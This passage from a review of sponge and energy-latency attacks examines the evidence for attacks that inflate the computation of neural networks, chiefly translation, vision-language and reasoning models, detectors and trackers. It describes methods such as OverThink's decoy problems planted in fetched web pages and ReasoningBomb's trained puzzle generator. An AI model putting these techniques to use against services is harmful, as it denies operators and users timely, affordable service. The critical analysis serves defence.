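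The experiment is good evidence that an outsider can find inputs that greatly slow a real system. The factor of 6,000 is much less reliable. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues repeat it in their survey, as do other papers, but the ordinary time of 1 millisecond looks too short. The WMT16 model needed about 90 milliseconds for an ordinary sentence on the researchers' own GPU, with no network in between. The researchers suspected that Azure was caching, meaning that it stored earlier answers and returned them when the same text came in again. If the ordinary sentences came from a cache, the factor compares a fresh translation with a stored one. If Azure's uncached time was also about 90 milliseconds, which is only a guess, 6 seconds would be a factor of about 67, much closer to the laboratory results. The 6 seconds are easier to trust, since both the researchers' server and Azure's own reports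 recorded delays of several seconds.

The paper also infers that Azure's energy use must have risen by a factor in the thousands. The researchers could not measure this, and the inference has the same problem with the baseline.

Because attacking a live service raises ethical questions, the team took some care. They paid for the service, sent only valid requests, and ran the experiment at night in the data centre's time zone, one request at a time. They made about 200,000 queries, including testing, and kept each input to 50 characters although Azure accepted up to 10,000. Afterwards they told Microsoft about the weakness and shared a draft of the paper. They then worked with Microsoft to have sponge examples added to the MITRE catalogue that later became ATLAS.

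The experiments didn't measure whether an attack delayed another customer's translation. The request that took 6 seconds was the researchers' own, and every experiment in the paper processed one input at a time. The results show that an outsider can make a request take much more time and energy, but they don't establish the third premise, that this denies people the service. The most direct evidence for that premise is one sentence in the paper, which reports that the attacks sometimes heated a GPU past the point where it slows itself down and sometimes crashed its drivers. A crashed driver would stop everyone's work on that machine, but the paper doesn't say how often this happened or with which inputs.

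The third premise is easier to defend when the victim needs to process the input that slows the network. If an attacker can change what a car's camera records, a slow network delays the car's own decisions, and no other user needs to be involved. Shumailov and colleagues give self-driving cars and guided missiles as examples, and their post on the Light Blue Touchpaper blog, *How to jam neural networks*, mentions cars and radar. But such cars and missiles rely mainly on vision, and the measured effect on vision networks was tiny.

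### Image classifiers

The team tested seven image classifiers, all trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos. These networks crop or scale every picture to a fixed size, so an attacker can't add work by enlarging the internal representation and has to reduce the number of zeros instead. On the simulated chip, processing the sponge images took about 1 to 3 percent more energy than processing ordinary photos. For one network, MobileNet, the genetic search produced images that took slightly less.

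An attacker had little room to increase energy use. On ResNet-18, a widely used classifier, processing ordinary photos already took 87 percent of the energy that the chip would need if it skipped no zeros, so even an input that left no zeros could have added only about 15 percent.

On real hardware, the effect nearly disappeared. Sponge images used about 1.5 percent more energy on an ordinary processor, and telling them apart reliably took 100 to 300 measurements of each kind of image. On the GPU, the standard deviation of the readings was over 15 percent, too high to evaluate the difference. According to the paper, only hardware that exploits fine-grained sparsity is vulnerable to this version of the attack.

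Some ordinary photos also took more energy to process than others. Pictures of greenhouses and howler monkeys produced the fewest zeros in ResNet-18, and pictures of wings and spotlights produced the most. An attacker could therefore send genuine photos from the categories that take the most energy, though the gain would again be small.

### Which chips skip zeros, and how much an attacker can gain

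The attack on zeros is irrelevant to most people who run an image classifier because their hardware doesn't skip zeros. Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, cite Samsung's mobile AI processor as hardware that does, and point to software that exploits zeros on ordinary processors. Nvidia's A100, a common data-centre GPU, gains speed from zeros only when two of every four weights are zero. The input doesn't change the weights, so an attacker can't remove those zeros by choosing a different picture. Shumailov and colleagues give Google's TPUs as an example of AI chips that don't exploit sparsity.

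On a chip that does skip zeros, the effect can be larger than 3 percent. In *Sparsity Turns Adversarial*, Krithivasan, Sen and Raghunathan (2020) made small changes to images so that a classifier would give the same answer with fewer zero activations. They avoided the flaw in the norm objective by using a smooth function that is close to 0 for a zero activation and close to 1 for any clearly positive one. The sum of its values approximates the number of non-zero activations, which the chip's workload depends on.

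In a simulation of Cnvlutin, a research chip that skips multiplications by zero, image changes too small to notice made four networks 1.12 to 1.43 times slower. With no limit on the changes, the range was 1.37 to 1.59. In one of the networks, VGG16, a little under half of the activations are normally zero, say 47 percent, so the chip does 53 of every 100 multiplications. The attack cuts the share of zeros by a factor of 1.79, to about 26 percent, so the chip does 74. That is 1.4 times as many multiplications, which matches the slowdown in the simulation. In the 600 milliseconds that the paper allows a self-driving car to notice an obstacle, the chip would process 21 frames instead of 30.

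The slowdown was much smaller on SparCE, a simulated general-purpose processor with extra features for skipping zeros. It was a factor of 1.04 to 1.14, because such a processor spends more of its time on other instructions and saves less from zeros. Both sets of figures come from simulators. It's unclear why Krithivasan and colleagues got so much more than the 1 to 3 percent reported in the sponge paper. Slowdowns and energy figures aren't directly comparable, but energy multiplied by time, which they also report, rose by a factor of 1.18 to 1.99 on Cnvlutin. They used a better objective, simpler networks and a different chip, and no experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

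Müller and Quiring found that the sponge images consist mostly of flat areas of a single colour. The early layers of an image network detect patterns such as edges, and a flat area contains none, so their outputs cluster tightly around zero. The next step, batch normalisation, rescales these values and shifts them by amounts learned in training. In common networks the shift is more often upwards. An upward shift moves almost all of a tight cluster above zero, where ReLU leaves the values unchanged. A detailed photo produces widely scattered values, so the same small shift lifts only a few of the negative ones above zero, and ReLU sets the rest to zero.

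An attacker who knows this hardly needs to search. Müller and Quiring generated nearly uniform images in practically no time, while the original methods took between about 20 minutes and two hours per image. On ResNet-18, 59 percent of the activations after ReLU were non-zero for ordinary photos, 67 percent for sponge images made with the original methods and 71 percent for the nearly uniform ones. Choosing the hundred ImageNet photos with the highest share gave 68 percent. The nearly uniform images also worked on networks other than the one they came from.

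The second premise therefore holds very well for image networks, since finding inputs that raise energy use is almost trivial, even for a blind attacker. But these inputs don't raise it much. Müller and Quiring measured the share of non-zero activations, not energy or time. In the sponge paper's results for ResNet-18, a rise in that share from 60 to 69 percent came with about 3 percent more energy use on the simulated chip. At that rate, a share of 71 percent would mean perhaps 4 percent more.

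### A failed reproduction

In *The SkipSponge Attack*, a paper on a different attack, which alters a model's stored parameters, te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2024) say they left sponge examples out of their comparison because the complete code was not public and they "failed to reproduce the results". Shumailov and colleagues, however, say in their paper that they released their attack code, the sponge examples they found and the simulator.

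It is hard to say how much this counts against the sponge paper, because te Lintelo and colleagues don't report which results they tried to reproduce or how far off they were. They worked only on networks that process or generate images, so they probably tried to reproduce the image results. Müller and Quiring reimplemented both image attacks, and their shares of non-zero activations were on average within 0.04 of the published ones (on a scale from 0 to 1). That is fairly good evidence that the image effect exists. The failed reproduction has little bearing on the text results, which matter most, and the Azure experiment is hard to repeat because the service may have changed in the years since.

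Much of this research relies on one simulator. Te Lintelo and colleagues used the sponge paper's simulator, with some additions, and say that the earlier work on sponge poisoning did too. If its assumptions about memory are wrong, the energy figures in all these papers are wrong in the same direction, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be.

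Te Lintelo and colleagues also tested when sparsity matters by replacing ReLU with LeakyReLU, which turns negative numbers into small negative numbers instead of zeros. Energy use rose to nearly the maximum even without an attack. An attacker can increase it very little, because the network already does almost all of the possible work on every input.

### Networks where zeros are the whole point

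The idea works better on spiking neural networks, whose neurons only occasionally send a brief pulse, or spike, to the neurons they connect to. On chips built for these networks, such as Intel's Loihi, a neuron that doesn't spike uses almost no energy, so the energy used per input is roughly proportional to the number of spikes, counting each spike once for every connection it travels along.

Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026), in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, attacked three such networks, which recognise handwritten digits, spoken digits and hand gestures. With full knowledge of the network and a change calculated separately for each input, they increased this count by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6. The networks still gave the same answer at least 98 percent of the time and reached their decisions at about the same moment or earlier, so a user would notice only that the battery ran down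 faster.

Calculating a new change for every input is too slow for attacking a device that is always watching or listening. The pair therefore also tested a single fixed pattern that an attacker could add to everything the sensor records, for instance with a steady light in front of a camera. This increased the count by a factor of only 1.09 to 1.24, and the network changed its answer on 9 to 27 percent of inputs, so the attack is weaker and easier to notice. For a device that recognises one gesture per second, they estimate about 70 joules of extra energy per day, or 7 watt-hours per year, which is less than a typical phone battery holds. They calculated these figures from Loihi's published energy per operation rather than measuring them on a chip.

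Raptis and Stratigopoulos contrast this with ordinary networks, where they consider the number of multiplications essentially independent of the input. They add that an earlier team tried and failed to find one reusable pattern that would make an object detector's forward pass use more computing resources. That team then attacked the step that removes overlapping boxes instead.

The sparsity hypothesis is correct about the mechanism but matters for only a small share of systems. An attacker can exploit it where the hardware skips zero activations and the network normally produces many of them, and even there the published increases are mostly well under a factor of two. The text results don't depend on zero activations, so they hold regardless of the simulator's accuracy.

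### Rate limits and the proposed cut-off

The fourth premise is that limiting the number of requests doesn't prevent the attack. Shumailov and colleagues argue that a sponge example increases the time and energy each request takes, so an attacker can do more damage without sending requests any faster. This is plainly right for an attacker who already has such an input. If an operator sets the limit assuming that a request takes 0.09 seconds, a request that takes 2.1 seconds runs about 23 times as long as planned.

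The paper's threat model assumes no rate limit, and one run of the search for an input on Azure involved about 25,000 requests (500 inputs in each of 50 rounds). At one request per second that takes about seven hours, and at one per minute it takes more than two weeks. A strict limit would have slowed the search considerably, but it would not have stopped someone who used many accounts, or who sent random characters and settled for a smaller effect.

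Shumailov and colleagues propose a cut-off as a defence. Before deploying a model, the operator measures how much time or energy ordinary inputs use and sets a threshold. The system then stops any request that goes over the threshold and returns an error message.

Judging by the paper's numbers, this would probably work well against the strongest sponge examples. In the WMT16 test on the simulated chip, a threshold three standard deviations above the average for ordinary inputs would be about 2,477 millijoules. An attacker could then make each request use at most 1.6 times the ordinary amount of energy, down from 31 times. But all the inputs in that test were the same length. Azure accepted texts 200 times longer than the ones in the experiment, and a fixed threshold low enough to stop a 50-character sponge example might also reject a long, legitimate document. The threshold would have to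 rise with the length of the input. An attacker can also keep sending requests just below it.

The researchers think a cut-off will often be enough when the danger is a drained battery, but not when a system has to react in time, because an error message doesn't give a car the picture of the road it needs. They say such a system needs to be designed for the slowest possible input and, if necessary, to have a safe fallback. They point to draft safety standards under which a confused self-driving car slows to a stop in its lane and alerts the driver.

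## Language and reasoning models: output length as the cost an outsider can raise

The largest increases in the sponge experiments probably came from translations that ran on until the software cut them off, and later researchers aimed for that outcome directly. A language model needs one pass for every token it writes, so the length of its output determines the amount of computation. An outsider can't add passes directly but can send an input that makes the model keep writing. A sentence that normally takes 30 passes to translate can then take 500. Exploiting the zeros in an image classifier offers an attacker far less, with a difference of only 1 to 3 percent in the sponge paper.

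Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, give the number of generated tokens as the smallest of three quantities:

generated tokens = min(length limit, context window − prompt tokens, natural stopping point)

A model's output can end at the length limit set by the operator, at the end of the context window (the most text the model can handle at once), or at its natural stopping point, where the model would produce an end-of-sequence token if nothing interrupted it. The attacker tries to push the natural stopping point past the other two.

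A limit on output length gives this attack a known ceiling. If a language model may write at most 4,096 tokens, no request can take more than about 4,096 writing passes, whatever the prompt. Such a ceiling is unusual. Gu and colleagues avoid the term "worst case" for most latency attacks because researchers usually find inputs that take a lot of work without showing that no input takes more.

### How the work grows with length

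Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*, calculate that the total computation for attention in an answer of *N* tokens grows with *N*³ without a KV cache and with *N*² with one. The rest of the computation, mainly multiplication by the weights, is the same for each token, so its total grows with *N*. It makes up most of the computation when answers are short. Dong and colleagues plotted the amount of arithmetic for two models against output length and got an almost straight line.

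Memory traffic grows faster than answer length when answers are long, and the effect is stronger on a busy server. Suppose the model from the earlier cache example, which stores 131,072 bytes per token, has 8 billion weights of two bytes each. Every pass fetches 16 gigabytes of weights plus the whole cache. After a very short prompt, an answer of 1,000 tokens needs about 16,100 gigabytes of memory traffic. An answer of 32,000 tokens needs about 579,000 gigabytes, which is 36 times the traffic for 32 times as many tokens. If the server instead fetches the weights once for 16 requests, each request's share of the weights falls to 1 gigabyte per pass. Each request still needs its own cache, so the long answer now needs 93 times as much traffic as the short one.

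A long prompt adds to this traffic too. In the same example, 20,000 tokens of attached documents would add 2.6 gigabytes to every pass.

### Delaying the end-of-sequence token

Most translation models allow much longer outputs than real translations need, and an attacker can use the difference. *NMTSloth*, a 2022 paper by Chen, Song and colleagues, examined 1,455 public models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. Of these, 1,370 allowed 500 to 600 output tokens, and none of the configuration files the team collected set a time limit. In a large collection of United Nations documents, the median translation length was between 24 and 42, depending on the languages, and the longest translation in the five language pairs the paper lists was 180. Ordinary text almost never reaches the limit, so developers have little reason to think about it.

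The attack starts from an ordinary sentence and needs white-box access. The attacker uses the model's parameters to calculate which word most influences the probability of the end-of-sequence token. They then try many small changes to that word, such as adding a letter or substituting another word that fits the grammar, and keep the one that gives the longest translation. In one example, adding a single letter to a German sentence raised the translation time from 0.876 to 20.382 seconds.

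That example is at the high end. Chen and colleagues tested three models, changing up to three words in each sentence. The most effective kind of change raised the number of passes by a factor of 40 on a model with a limit of 512 tokens, and by factors of 4.3 and 2.3 on the other two, which had a limit of 200. The limits differ only by a factor of 2.6, so the rest of the gap must come from the length of the normal translations and how close the attack got to the limit. A factor of 40 under a limit of 512 is possible only if the normal translations averaged 13 tokens or fewer.

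Chen and colleagues argue that lowering the limit is impractical, because a limit of 42 would cut off half of the translations from Chinese to Russian. A limit of 42 is too low, but this is a weak argument against 200, which was already the limit in two of their three test models. If they measured length in the same tokens as the limit, no translation in the five language pairs was longer than 180. Someone who translates whole paragraphs at once would need a higher limit.

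They also ran one of the models on a Samsung phone. Translating an altered sentence 300 times used 30 percent of the battery, while the original, which differed by one character, used less than 1 percent. This ratio of more than 30 is hard to reconcile with their measurements of the same model on a server processor, where the attack raised energy use by a factor of less than 5 on average. They don't explain the difference. Because the phone test used only one sentence, it shows that an attack can drain a battery quickly but doesn't give a good estimate of how quickly it usually would.

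Other researchers applied the same idea to images and speech. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list attacks that maximise the number of writing passes in image captioning (2022) and speech recognition (2023). In *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024) attacked models that answer questions about pictures. They made imperceptible changes to an image to delay the end-of-sequence token, make the model's predictions less certain and make its tokens more varied. On four models, the answers became 7.87 times as long for one standard set of photos and 8.56 times as long for another.

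Text is harder to attack this way than images. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether that helps, but there is no such thing as a slightly different token. Dong and colleagues got around this by giving every possible token a weight at every position of a text and adjusting the weights gradually. Their method, Engorgio, minimises

∑ P(end-of-sequence token after position *i*) + λ × mismatch with the model's own predictions

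where the sum runs over all positions up to the length limit and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The mismatch term is there because the attacker sends only the first 32 tokens of the optimised text, and the model writes the rest itself. A text with no natural ending is useless to the attacker if the model would never continue the prompt that way.

They tested 13 open models from 2019 to 2023, again with white-box access. On most of them, the prompts pushed the average output length to around 90 percent of the maximum or more. The evolved inputs from the sponge paper were much less reliable. They raised the average from 179 to 834 tokens on the chat model Alpaca but lowered it from 232 to 155 on Samantha, another chat model. Openly asking for a longer output also failed to lengthen the answers on most of the chat models, and often shortened them.

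The main results for several chat models depend on a low temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely token. Samantha averaged 944 tokens at a temperature of 0.1, where it nearly always picks the most likely token, but 406 at 0.7. A single less likely token can divert the text from what the attacker planned, and the model then ends its answer normally. On the many services that let users choose the temperature, an attacker can set it low.

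Engorgio prompts also seem to work poorly on newer models. Liu and colleagues tried some on ten models, none newer than 2025. The answers averaged 282 to 731 tokens, depending on the length of the prompt, compared with 1,158 for short factual questions. This is good evidence that such prompts don't work on newer models that the attacker can't inspect. Liu and colleagues tested black-box use only, so their results are little guide to what an attacker could do by optimising a prompt with a newer model's parameters.

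In *VIDDoS*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) attacked models that answer questions about videos. Verbose images had almost no effect on these models, probably because the models combine many frames and a faint change gets lost. The team therefore replaced a small area in the corner of every frame with a pattern. They computed it once, with white-box access, and could then add it to videos they hadn't used in the computation. The pattern steers the model towards a long, repetitive text and makes "yes", "no" and the end-of-sequence token unlikely at the start. On one model, answers to questions about driving videos grew from 2 tokens to an average of 411.

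### What a factor of 206 means

That factor is large mainly because the normal answer was only 2 tokens long, compared with 411 under attack. The driving questions call for a yes or a no, so normal answers are very short. When Tang and colleagues asked the same model general questions, the attack produced more text, 463 tokens, but the normal answers averaged 31 tokens, so the factor fell to 15.

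If an attack always makes the model generate text up to the length limit, it increases output length by a factor equal to the limit divided by the length of a normal answer. The table compares this factor with the increases the attacks achieved.

| Model and inputs | Normal length | Length under attack | Limit | Factor achieved | Limit ÷ normal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, mixed prompts | 819 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
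| Samantha, mixed prompts | 232 | 944 | 1,024 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Samantha, mixed prompts | 314 | 3,952 | 4,096 | 12.6 | 13.1 |
| Video-LLaVA, general questions | 31 | 463 | 512 | 15 | 17 |
| Video-LLaVA, driving questions | 2 | 411 | 512 | 206 | 256 |

(The lengths and limits from Dong and colleagues, in the first three rows, include the prompt.)

The last column predicts most of these factors fairly well, even without any information about the attacks. Samantha is the clearest case. When Dong and colleagues raised the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 and kept the model and method the same, the factor tripled. At the other extreme, LLaMA-2-7B, which has no chat training, already reached the limit on 69 percent of ordinary prompts. Engorgio raised this to 100 percent, a complete success by the attack's own standard, but the average length rose by only a quarter.

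A shorter normal answer raises the factor without adding any work, as with the yes-or-no question in the earlier example. The factor is useful for judging how far off an operator's plans would be if they assumed normal answers. The number of tokens is a better measure of how much work one request can cause.

Averaging can also inflate a factor. On another model, LLaVA-NeXT-Video, the average length of the driving answers grew from 28.4 tokens to 333.5, a factor of about 12, but Tang and colleagues list it as 67. For random noise, which raised the average length by only 10 percent, they list 5.15. They probably calculated a ratio for each video and averaged the ratios, which gives a lot of weight to videos whose normal answers are very short. For example, if two normal answers have 2 and 98 tokens and the attack lengthens both to 300, the ratios are 150 and about 3. Their average is about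 77, although the total output is only 6 times as long.

The abstract of the VidDoS paper also says that latency rises by more than a factor of 15. This seems to be a mistake that understates the effect. On one model, the average time rose from 0.16 to 15.57 seconds, an increase of about 15 seconds but a factor of 97. The attack that multiplied the number of output tokens by 206 raised the time from 0.38 to 11.47 seconds, a factor of 30. Time grew by a smaller factor than the token count because the model has to process the video before it writes anything, and that takes most of the 0.38 seconds.

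The token counts aren't very stable either. For Qwen3-VL on the driving videos, Tang and colleagues report averages of 173, 395 and 487 tokens in experiments that appear to use much the same setup. All three are far above the normal 2 tokens, so the effect is real, but its exact size depends on details the paper doesn't make clear.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model generates reasoning tokens to work through a problem before it answers, and it generates more of them when the problem looks harder. Operators have to allow long outputs because difficult problems need them. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, averaged 18,136 tokens on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. In Dong and colleagues' tests of older models, the highest output limit was 4,096 tokens.

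An attacker doesn't need to be a user of the service. Many applications fetch web pages or documents to help the model answer a question. In the OverThink attack, which Kumar, Roh and colleagues introduced in 2025, the attacker puts a decoy problem that takes many steps to solve into such a page. When someone asks a question and the application fetches the page, the model works through the decoy in its reasoning tokens before answering the original question. The user gets a correct answer after an unusually long wait. Because the attacker sends no requests to the service, a limit on requests per account doesn't restrain them.

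Liu and colleagues tested a version of OverThink and found that output length varied widely between models. MiniMax-M2 generated 31,498 tokens on average, GPT-5 11,301 and DeepSeek-R1 1,067. For short factual questions, the same three models generated 947, 1,232 and 791 tokens. The comparison is rough because Liu and colleagues don't report results for the same questions without the decoys, but the decoys seem to have had little effect on DeepSeek-R1's output length and to account for most of MiniMax-M2's.

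ReasoningBomb attacks through the prompt. It trains a language model to write short, natural-sounding puzzles that make other models reason for a long time. The obvious training method, sending each puzzle to a target model and rewarding those with the longest answers, gets slower as the puzzles get better. In the paper's test, seven puzzles of increasing strength took between 23 and 191 seconds each. At 191 seconds per request, one of the search runs against Azure, with 25,000 requests, would have taken 55 days.

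They avoided the wait by training a small network to predict how much reasoning a puzzle would trigger, based on the internal state of an open model that had read the puzzle but not yet started writing. Given two new puzzles, the network correctly predicted which would lead to more tokens 71 percent of the time, and it did equally well on a second model. This was good enough for training. It also suggests that an operator could estimate the length of an answer in advance, though a predictor that gets three in ten comparisons wrong would misjudge many honest requests.

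With prompts of up to 256 tokens, ReasoningBomb made the ten models generate 18,759 tokens on average. The eight reasoning models among them averaged 19,263 reasoning tokens. The ten include GPT-5 (6,783 tokens in total), Gemini 3 (21,646) and Claude 4.5 (24,701). These three came out in 2025, and newer models may stop sooner or reason for longer, so these counts are not a good guide to them.

Again, the factor is a poor measure of the amount of work. Kimi-K2, which doesn't reason before answering, went from 48 tokens on short factual questions to 2,688 under attack, a factor of 56. Nemotron-3, a reasoning model, went from 4,464 to 28,537, a factor of only 6.4, but it generated more than ten times as many tokens under attack as Kimi-K2 did.

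### Which comparison is fair?

Liu and colleagues report that ReasoningBomb makes models generate 6 to 7 times as many tokens as benign queries do, and that its amplification ratio is 286.7. The table shows how much the result depends on which queries count as benign.

| Comparison | Average tokens generated | Factor for ReasoningBomb |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 1,158 | 16.2 |
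| Reasoning questions (SimpleBench) | 4,267 | 4.4 |
| Mathematics problems (AIME 2024) | 11,926 | 1.57 |
| Puzzles from a language model with no attack training | 13,904 | 1.35 |

The factor of 6 to 7 comes from averaging the first two rows, which is reasonable for a general chat service, where most questions are easy. On a service for mathematicians, AIME problems would be the better comparison, and the factor would be 1.57. The attack has its smallest advantage in the last row, where an attacker who asks a language model for hard puzzles gets about three quarters of the effect without training anything.

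The ratio of 286.7 is the number of tokens the model generates divided by the number in the prompt, which was about 17,096 divided by 60 for the version of the attack with the shortest prompts. It is not an amplification factor, because it doesn't compare the attack with an ordinary request. Ordinary requests can also have high ratios. A 10-token factual question that gets the average answer of 1,158 tokens has a ratio of 116, and AIME problems have a ratio of 97.

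The ratio of output length to prompt length can also fall while the server's work increases. If an attacker adds 540 tokens of harmless text to a 60-token prompt and the answer stays the same length, the ratio drops from 285 to 28, although the server does slightly more work. Liu and colleagues argue that the shortest prompt causes the provider the highest cost, but this doesn't follow from their cost formula, which adds the prompt tokens to the generated ones. If the model reaches a fixed output limit either way, a longer prompt costs the provider more. Short prompts matter when the attacker pays for input or has little room for text, but Liu and colleagues assume an attacker with a flat-fee subscription, who pays nothing extra for a longer prompt.

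### Hard questions and attacks

If competition problems produce almost two thirds as many tokens as an attack, an operator can't treat a long answer as a sign of an attack. Liu and colleagues tested a detector that combined a filter for unnatural text, a language model that judged whether a prompt was meant to cause excessive reasoning, and a check on the beginning of the output. It caught all the Engorgio prompts but flagged fewer than 2 percent of the ReasoningBomb prompts and about 1 percent of the AIME problems. The judge was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a better one might catch more. But ReasoningBomb prompts are puzzles in normal English, and it isn't clear what a better judge would look for.

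The result for Engorgio is not very solid, because the detector was checked for false alarms on carefully edited questions. It raised none on SimpleQA and hardly any on AIME. Dong and colleagues tested a similar filter for unnatural text on their own prompts and concluded that it would block too many legitimate users, because real queries vary so much. People paste in error messages, mix languages and make typing mistakes. The two findings are compatible if the filter works well only on clean text.

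In principle, a good test for most attacks on output length is to remove what the attacker added and see whether the model gives an equally useful answer with less work. A sentence without the added letter gets a translation that is just as good and far shorter. The driving video without the pattern gets a yes or a no. A question without the decoy page gets the same answer. An operator could run the comparison for decoy pages, because the application knows which pages it fetched, but with an altered sentence or video, the operator usually has only the altered version.

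ReasoningBomb fails this test because the whole prompt is the puzzle, so there is nothing to remove, and the reasoning is a real attempt to solve it. Honest users also ask questions that have no answer, often without knowing it, and a model may need thousands of tokens to find that out. An attack puzzle therefore can't be identified just by its lack of a solution, even though some of the examples Liu and colleagues used to start the training contain contradictory conditions. Models can also waste tokens without an attacker, since other researchers cited by Liu and colleagues have found that reasoning models sometimes reason at length about very simple questions.

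A mathematician and an attacker may send the same puzzle and differ only in whether they want the answer, which a single request doesn't reveal. A series of requests might, because an account that sends hundreds of unrelated puzzles, all running close to the output limit, looks different from a person working on one problem. However, an attacker can spread the puzzles over many accounts.

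## Deadlines: when a late answer counts as no answer

A chatbot user can usually wait another ten seconds for an answer, but a car has to detect a pedestrian while it can still stop. In a system like the car's, every result has a deadline, and a correct result that arrives late may be as useless as none. Availability then means the share of results that arrive by the deadline.

A system can be fast on average and still miss deadlines. Suppose a car's camera system must process each frame within 100 milliseconds. System A takes 60 milliseconds for every frame. System B takes 20 milliseconds for 95 frames out of 100 and 500 milliseconds for the other five. System B is faster on average, at 44 milliseconds, but it misses 5 percent of its deadlines. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car travels about 7 metres while System B processes each slow frame.

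Delays can also add up. A camera that records 30 frames per second delivers one every 33 milliseconds. If the computer needs 50 milliseconds per frame, it falls another 17 milliseconds behind with each one. Unless it drops frames, it is a second behind after 60 of them.

Gu and colleagues recommend reporting how many percentage points an attack adds to the share of missed deadlines. A ratio works badly because a well-built system normally misses almost no deadlines, so the divisor would be zero or close to it. They also point out that no single deadline suits every car, since the acceptable delay depends on speed, braking distance and the camera, among other things. The studies below use deadlines from 30 to 500 milliseconds, which explains some of the disagreements between them.

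A battery-powered sensor has a much longer deadline. If a technician replaces the battery once a year, the battery has to last a year. A few extra milliseconds per measurement may not matter, but the extra energy does.

### Keeping a network from stopping early

An adaptive network does less work on easy inputs. In one common design, the multi-exit network, small classifiers called exits sit at several points between the layers. Each calculates a probability for every possible answer. If the highest probability exceeds a threshold, say 90 percent, the network stops and returns that answer. Otherwise it continues to the next exit.

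The attacker changes the pixels slightly so that the probabilities at the early exits stay close to even. No answer reaches the threshold there, so the image goes through all the layers. Suppose 70 percent of ordinary images leave at an exit that requires a quarter of the full computation, and the rest go to the end. The average per image is 47.5 percent of the full computation. If the attacker makes every image go through all the layers, the average roughly doubles, and an image that would have left early takes four times as much computation.

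Other adaptive networks skip individual layers. A small gate before each layer uses intermediate results to determine whether that layer runs. ILFO, one of the 2020 attacks, makes small changes to an image so that more layers run. It uses the network's intermediate outputs as a stand-in for energy, so the attacker doesn't have to measure energy directly. According to Gu and colleagues, ILFO restored up to 100 percent of the arithmetic that such networks save. If a network normally skips 40 percent of its arithmetic, restoring all of it means 1.67 times as much work.

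An attacker can't get more than that, because the network has no further layers to run. If an engineer has checked that the network meets its deadline with every layer switched on, these attacks pose little timing risk. They are a problem if the engineer planned for the average running time or counted on the energy savings to make a battery last.

DeepSloth, a 2021 attack on multi-exit networks, removed 90 to 100 percent of the benefit of early exits, on a measure that combines how many images exit early and how much computation they save. With white-box access, it also lowered accuracy by 75 to 99 percent, so anyone checking the answers would have noticed.

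In one DeepSloth experiment, the first part of the network ran on a small device and the rest in the cloud. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, the attack sent 96 percent of the images on to the cloud, and the average time rose from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds. On Tiny ImageNet, it sent nearly all of them, and the time rose from 7.4 to about 11 milliseconds. The amplification factors are 22 and 1.5, yet the system ended up equally slow. With a deadline of 10 milliseconds, the average image is late in both cases, and with a deadline of 20 it is on time in both. (The paper's headline range of 1.5 to 5 is a different quantity. It compares the added delay with the roughly 2 milliseconds the attacker spends on each image.)

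An attack can also slow a network by accident. Gu and colleagues cite a study of a multi-exit language classifier in which attacks designed only to cause wrong answers also made the network stop later.

### Flooding an object detector

An object detector produces many candidate boxes, often several around the same car, and non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Overload*, divide it into four steps:

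1. Delete the boxes with low confidence.
2. Sort the rest by confidence.
3. Calculate how much the boxes overlap.
4. Remove each box that overlaps too much with a more confident one.

The third step takes the most work when there are many boxes. A common implementation keeps the box with the highest confidence score, compares it with all the others, deletes those that overlap with it, and repeats the process with the boxes that are left. If 1,000 boxes surround a single car, the first round deletes all the others after 999 comparisons. The program needs 499,500 comparisons if none of the 1,000 boxes overlap, because it deletes none and has to compare every pair.

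An attacker therefore wants many small, confident boxes that don't overlap. Phantom Sponges, an attack from 2023, creates them with one fixed pattern that the attacker can add to any image. The attack is designed to preserve the detections of real objects, which makes it harder to notice. Schoof, Koffas and colleagues (2024) refined the attack in *Beyond PhantomSponges* to reduce the overlap further, and suppression time on one small detector rose by up to 550 percent.

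*Overload* reports some of the largest published slowdowns for this step. On a Jetson NX, a small computer for robots and vehicles, the YOLOv5s detector normally took about 16.4 milliseconds per image, including suppression. Under attack it took about 13 times as long, or roughly 213 milliseconds. The detector can produce at most 25,200 candidates, and the attack created over 20,000 phantom ones in more than 90 percent of images.

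Preserving the real detections makes the attack weaker. Gu and colleagues report that the most aggressive setting of Groundswell, a later attack, raised the number of candidates from 101 to about 19,000 and the total time from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, but the detector kept only 18 percent of its original detections. In the stealthiest setting, it kept 64 percent and the total time was 24 milliseconds. Only the aggressive setting exceeded the 30-millisecond deadline Groundswell's developers chose.

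### Filling the tracker's memory

Detectors usually cap the number of boxes they pass on per frame, which limits the effect of a flood of boxes on later stages. *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) avoids this cap by attacking the tracker, the program that links boxes from one frame to the next.

For each frame, a tracker predicts where every known object should be and matches these predictions to the new boxes that fit them best. A box that matches no prediction starts a new track, usually after it has appeared in several frames in a row. A track without a matching box stays in memory for a while, because a pedestrian may only have walked behind a parked van.

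The tracker compares every track with every box, so ten tracks and ten boxes require 100 comparisons. Suppose the detector passes on at most 100 boxes per frame and the tracker keeps lost tracks for 30 frames. An attacker who fills every frame with new phantom boxes could build up about 3,000 tracks, which means 300,000 comparisons per frame, without exceeding the detector's limit.

SlowTrack spreads the phantoms over different parts of the image. The attacker makes boxes appear in one region until the tracker has started tracks for them, then moves to the next region. Shortly before the tracker would delete a region's tracks, the attacker makes the boxes there appear again. The attacker needs the detector's parameters, but not the exact details of the tracker.

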